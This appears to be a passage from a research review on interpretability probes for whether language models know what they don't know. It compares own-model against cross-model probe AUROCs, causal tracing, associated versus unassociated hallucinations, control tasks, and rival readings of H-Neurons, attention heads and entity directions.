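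A further test added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. The table shows the AUROC from a model's own states minus the AUROC from the best other model's states, at the best layer and on the questions where the models disagreed. Asterisks mark statistically significant advantages.

| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.056* | +0.081* | +0.035* | +0.005 | −0.145 |
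| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.065* | +0.030* | +0.042* | −0.007 | −0.090 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.033 | +0.039* | +0.031* | +0.011 | −0.096 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +0.005 | +0.012 | +0.045* | +0.001 | +0.015 |

The large negative values for GSM1K are imprecise, because any two of the smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions.

The advantage on facts is real but small. The published differences imply an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.59 for the three smaller models' own states on the TriviaQA disagreements, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 on the full dataset. Most of the signal a probe uses on TriviaQA is therefore also available from another model.

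The test is also biased against the other model's states. In the example with models A and B, the probe that detected B's knowledge perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 on the 20 disagreements, because B is right exactly where A is wrong. A probe on A's states could then score higher, with an AUROC of 0.5, even if it detected nothing about A's knowledge. This bias can't explain all of the result for Gemma on TriviaQA, where Gemma's own states scored about 0.56, which is above chance, and the best other model's states scored about 0.48. A cleaner test would train a probe on both models' states and check whether it beats a probe on the other model's states alone when tested on every question.

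The advantage depends on the layer. On factual questions, it was close to zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive somewhere between about layers 10 and 15, and grew towards the end of the network. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which the model retrieves the requested attribute in its upper layers. The advantage stayed around zero at every depth on MATH and was mostly negative on GSM1K. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect from the question.

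They also measured how much of the signal comes from the names and nouns in a question. They replaced each question with "This text discusses" followed by those words, and trained new probes to predict success on the original question. These probes kept 54% of the above-chance AUROC on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. The result could reflect the model's familiarity with the topic, but it could also reflect the question's difficulty, since a list of names shows how obscure a topic is. Repeating the test with another model's states would help to separate these explanations.

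### Where P(IK) probes get their information

If a model has information about its own knowledge, it might compute it separately or produce it in the course of answering. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, tested this in eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question, then trained a linear probe on the final-layer hidden state at the end of the question to predict the share of answers that were correct. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(IK), they left the language model unchanged.

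They then used causal tracing, which damages a model's input and repairs one internal state at a time. They replaced the tokens of the subject's name with zeros, which lowered both the probability of the correct answer and the probe's output. Next, they restored the original hidden state at one layer and position, and measured how far each quantity recovered. If answering and confidence use the same parts of the model, the two should recover in proportion:

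$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{damaged}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{damaged}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{damaged}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{damaged}}}$$

Here $m$ is the probability of the correct answer's first token and $p$ is the probe's output. Suppose the damage lowers $m$ from 0.8 to 0.2 and $p$ from 0.9 to 0.3. If restoring one state brings $m$ halfway back, to 0.5, it should also bring $p$ halfway back, to 0.6.

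In most cases, this rule accounted for more than 60% of the variation in $m$ between locations. The researchers also removed whole attention and feed-forward layers one at a time. When removing a layer lowered accuracy, it tended to change the probe's output too. This relationship was weaker, explaining a median of 33% of the variation, but it was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. Teplica and colleagues conclude that the confidence signal comes mainly from the process of answering, with no separate reasoning about uncertainty.

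The evidence supports a large overlap, but the method makes that result more likely. The model computes its first answer token from the same final-layer hidden state that the probe reads, so damage to that state is likely to affect both the answer and the probe's output. Erasing the name also removes any signal of whether it is familiar, and restoring the name's hidden state would restore that signal along with the answer. The tracing results are therefore compatible with a probe that measures familiarity.

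Restoring a token also sometimes affected the probe's confidence and the model's answer differently. When the question asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, "Google". Information about confidence and about the answer often reached the last position through attention in different layers. Teplica and colleagues consider such differences small, but their experiments altered whole layers and could not show whether the same heads or neurons contribute to both confidence and the answer.

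### Wrong answers from the same recall process

A signal that arises while a model answers may show whether the model recalled something, but not whether it recalled the right thing. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. If the model has little information about a person, it may instead produce a city it has not learned to connect with the name.

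They call errors like the Chicago one associated hallucinations and the other kind unassociated hallucinations. To sort the errors, they gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts asking for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people in Wikidata. For each prompt, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. In LLaMA, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were unassociated.

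Associated errors resembled correct answers in most of the internal measurements. The hidden states at the name had about the same norm in both cases, and attention carried about as much information from the name to the end of the prompt. At layer 25, the final hidden states of correct answers and associated errors overlapped, while those of unassociated errors formed a separate cluster.

Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA. Mistral's results were similar.

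| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Final-layer hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Views of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the hidden states do, so much of the hidden states' success could come from familiarity. Unassociated errors made up 94% of LLaMA's answers for the least popular group of people and 34% for the most popular group, where another 14% were associated errors.

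Training the model to refuse had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering those it got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among those it had originally answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for that kind of question only to 33%.

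The labels explain some of this. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors because they depend on the name as strongly as correct answers do, so similar attention flow is expected, as they acknowledge. They point out that altering the hidden states at the name and at the last token, which they didn't use for labelling, also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways. However, they go too far in concluding that internal states have little to do with truth. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, while page views score 0.48 on the same errors, so the hidden state contains some information about correctness beyond fame. They also read the last token only at the final layer, and another layer might predict correctness better.

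This implies that a head involved in recall can copy "Chicago" from Obama's name as strongly as it would copy a correct attribute. The activity of such heads and neurons can show that recall produced nothing, but it may reveal little when recall produced the wrong thing. This is compatible with the own-state advantage on factual questions, because whether recall produces anything depends on what a particular model learned. The signal can therefore reflect the model's own memory without indicating whether what it recalls is true.

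### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this, using probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

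On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network's result is much weaker evidence of what the model encodes.

Later researchers disputed the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed, random labels may produce a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes used representations from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe.

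To adapt the idea to the knowledge boundary, a researcher could label each name "known" or "unknown" at random. A probe might do well on this control by memorising each name's label if the same names occur in the training and test questions, but it can do no better than chance if every test name is new. The control is therefore most useful for datasets with several questions about each subject.

A related control is to shuffle the correctness labels and repeat a search for neurons. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* keeps only neurons that the search selects in more than 60% of resampled training sets. No neurons passed that threshold when the labels were shuffled, so the neurons found with the real labels are unlikely to be products of chance.

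Neither control rules out the rival interpretations. A probe that measures familiarity would fail on random labels and succeed on real ones, so it would have high selectivity. Controls for specific alternatives are more useful here. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares probes with a baseline that uses only the words and lengths of the question and answer. Its regressions also include the share of 20 sampled answers that were correct, to check whether a signal after the answer adds information beyond how well the model knows the question.

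### H-Neurons: compliance or obscurity

Gao and colleagues interpret H-Neurons as reflecting a general disposition to comply. They compare a model that invents an answer to a person who lies because others expect a reply. Their over-compliance experiments support this interpretation, since scaling the neurons changed how the models responded to false premises and harmful requests.

The compliance reading fits less well with how the H-Neurons were found. The probe had to separate wrong answers from right ones, with refusals excluded. A model that answers correctly is also complying with the user, so a neuron that was equally active whenever the model complied would not have helped the probe. The compliance reading therefore needs a further assumption, for example that the model has to override a tendency to decline when it lacks the fact, and that H-Neurons are more active when it does so.

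H-Neurons may respond to obscure subjects or difficult questions rather than to the model's own lack of knowledge. This is the strongest alternative explanation, and the choice of training questions doesn't rule it out. The transfer to biomedical questions doesn't either, because those also range from common to obscure. Even if this explanation is right, scaling the neurons could still affect compliance, since a component can influence behaviour that it doesn't normally control.

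Three tests would help distinguish between the readings. Researchers could match right and wrong answers by the popularity of their subjects to see how much accuracy the H-Neuron probe loses. They could train the same kind of probe on one model's neurons to predict another model's errors. They could also apply the H-Neuron probe to associated hallucinations, which mostly concern well-known people. It should fail on these if it detects obscurity, but there is no obvious reason for it to fail if it detects compliance.

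### Attention heads: knowledge, recall or uncertainty

Yuksekgonul and colleagues interpret strong attention to the name in a question as a sign that the model will answer correctly. The best alternative explanation is that the model is recalling a strong association, whether right or wrong. Cheang and colleagues tested this most directly. Their attention-based detector scored 0.92 on errors that did not come from such an association but only 0.58 on errors that did, which favours the alternative.

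RAUQ needs a different explanation because it uses attention to the preceding token, which often isn't part of a name. Vazhentsev and colleagues propose that this attention reflects how naturally a token follows, which is close to next-token uncertainty. A useful test would compare answers with the same token probabilities and check whether the heads' attention still distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

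To explain Head Entropy, Ostmeier and colleagues propose that attention spreads out over material the model learned poorly, which would make the signal a form of self-knowledge. The strongest alternative explanation is that the signal reflects question difficulty, particularly in the version that reads only the question, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text embeddings also predict success on trivia well. Ostmeier and colleagues did not test whether one model's heads predict another model's errors, a test that would show how much of the signal is specific to the model.

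### Entity directions: memory of a subject or of a fact

Ferrando and colleagues interpret their directions for known and unknown names as a form of self-knowledge, in which the model represents whether it can recall facts about an entity. The strongest alternative is that the directions measure only familiarity with the name. Their labels apply to whole names, so they can't distinguish between these interpretations.

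Even if the signal reflects familiarity, it is partly about the particular model. Recent songs activated the latents for unknown names, but a newer model might know those songs, so the activation probably reflects what this model had seen. In such cases, another model's states would be a poor guide to this model's familiarity with a name, although the two models might agree on most older names.

But a model can be familiar with a name without knowing the fact needed to answer a question. To distinguish the two, a researcher could teach a model one new fact about a subject it already knows, then compare questions about that fact with questions about other facts on the same subject that it still lacks. A familiarity signal at the name would be the same for both, while a signal about the model's own knowledge should change only for the fact it had learned.
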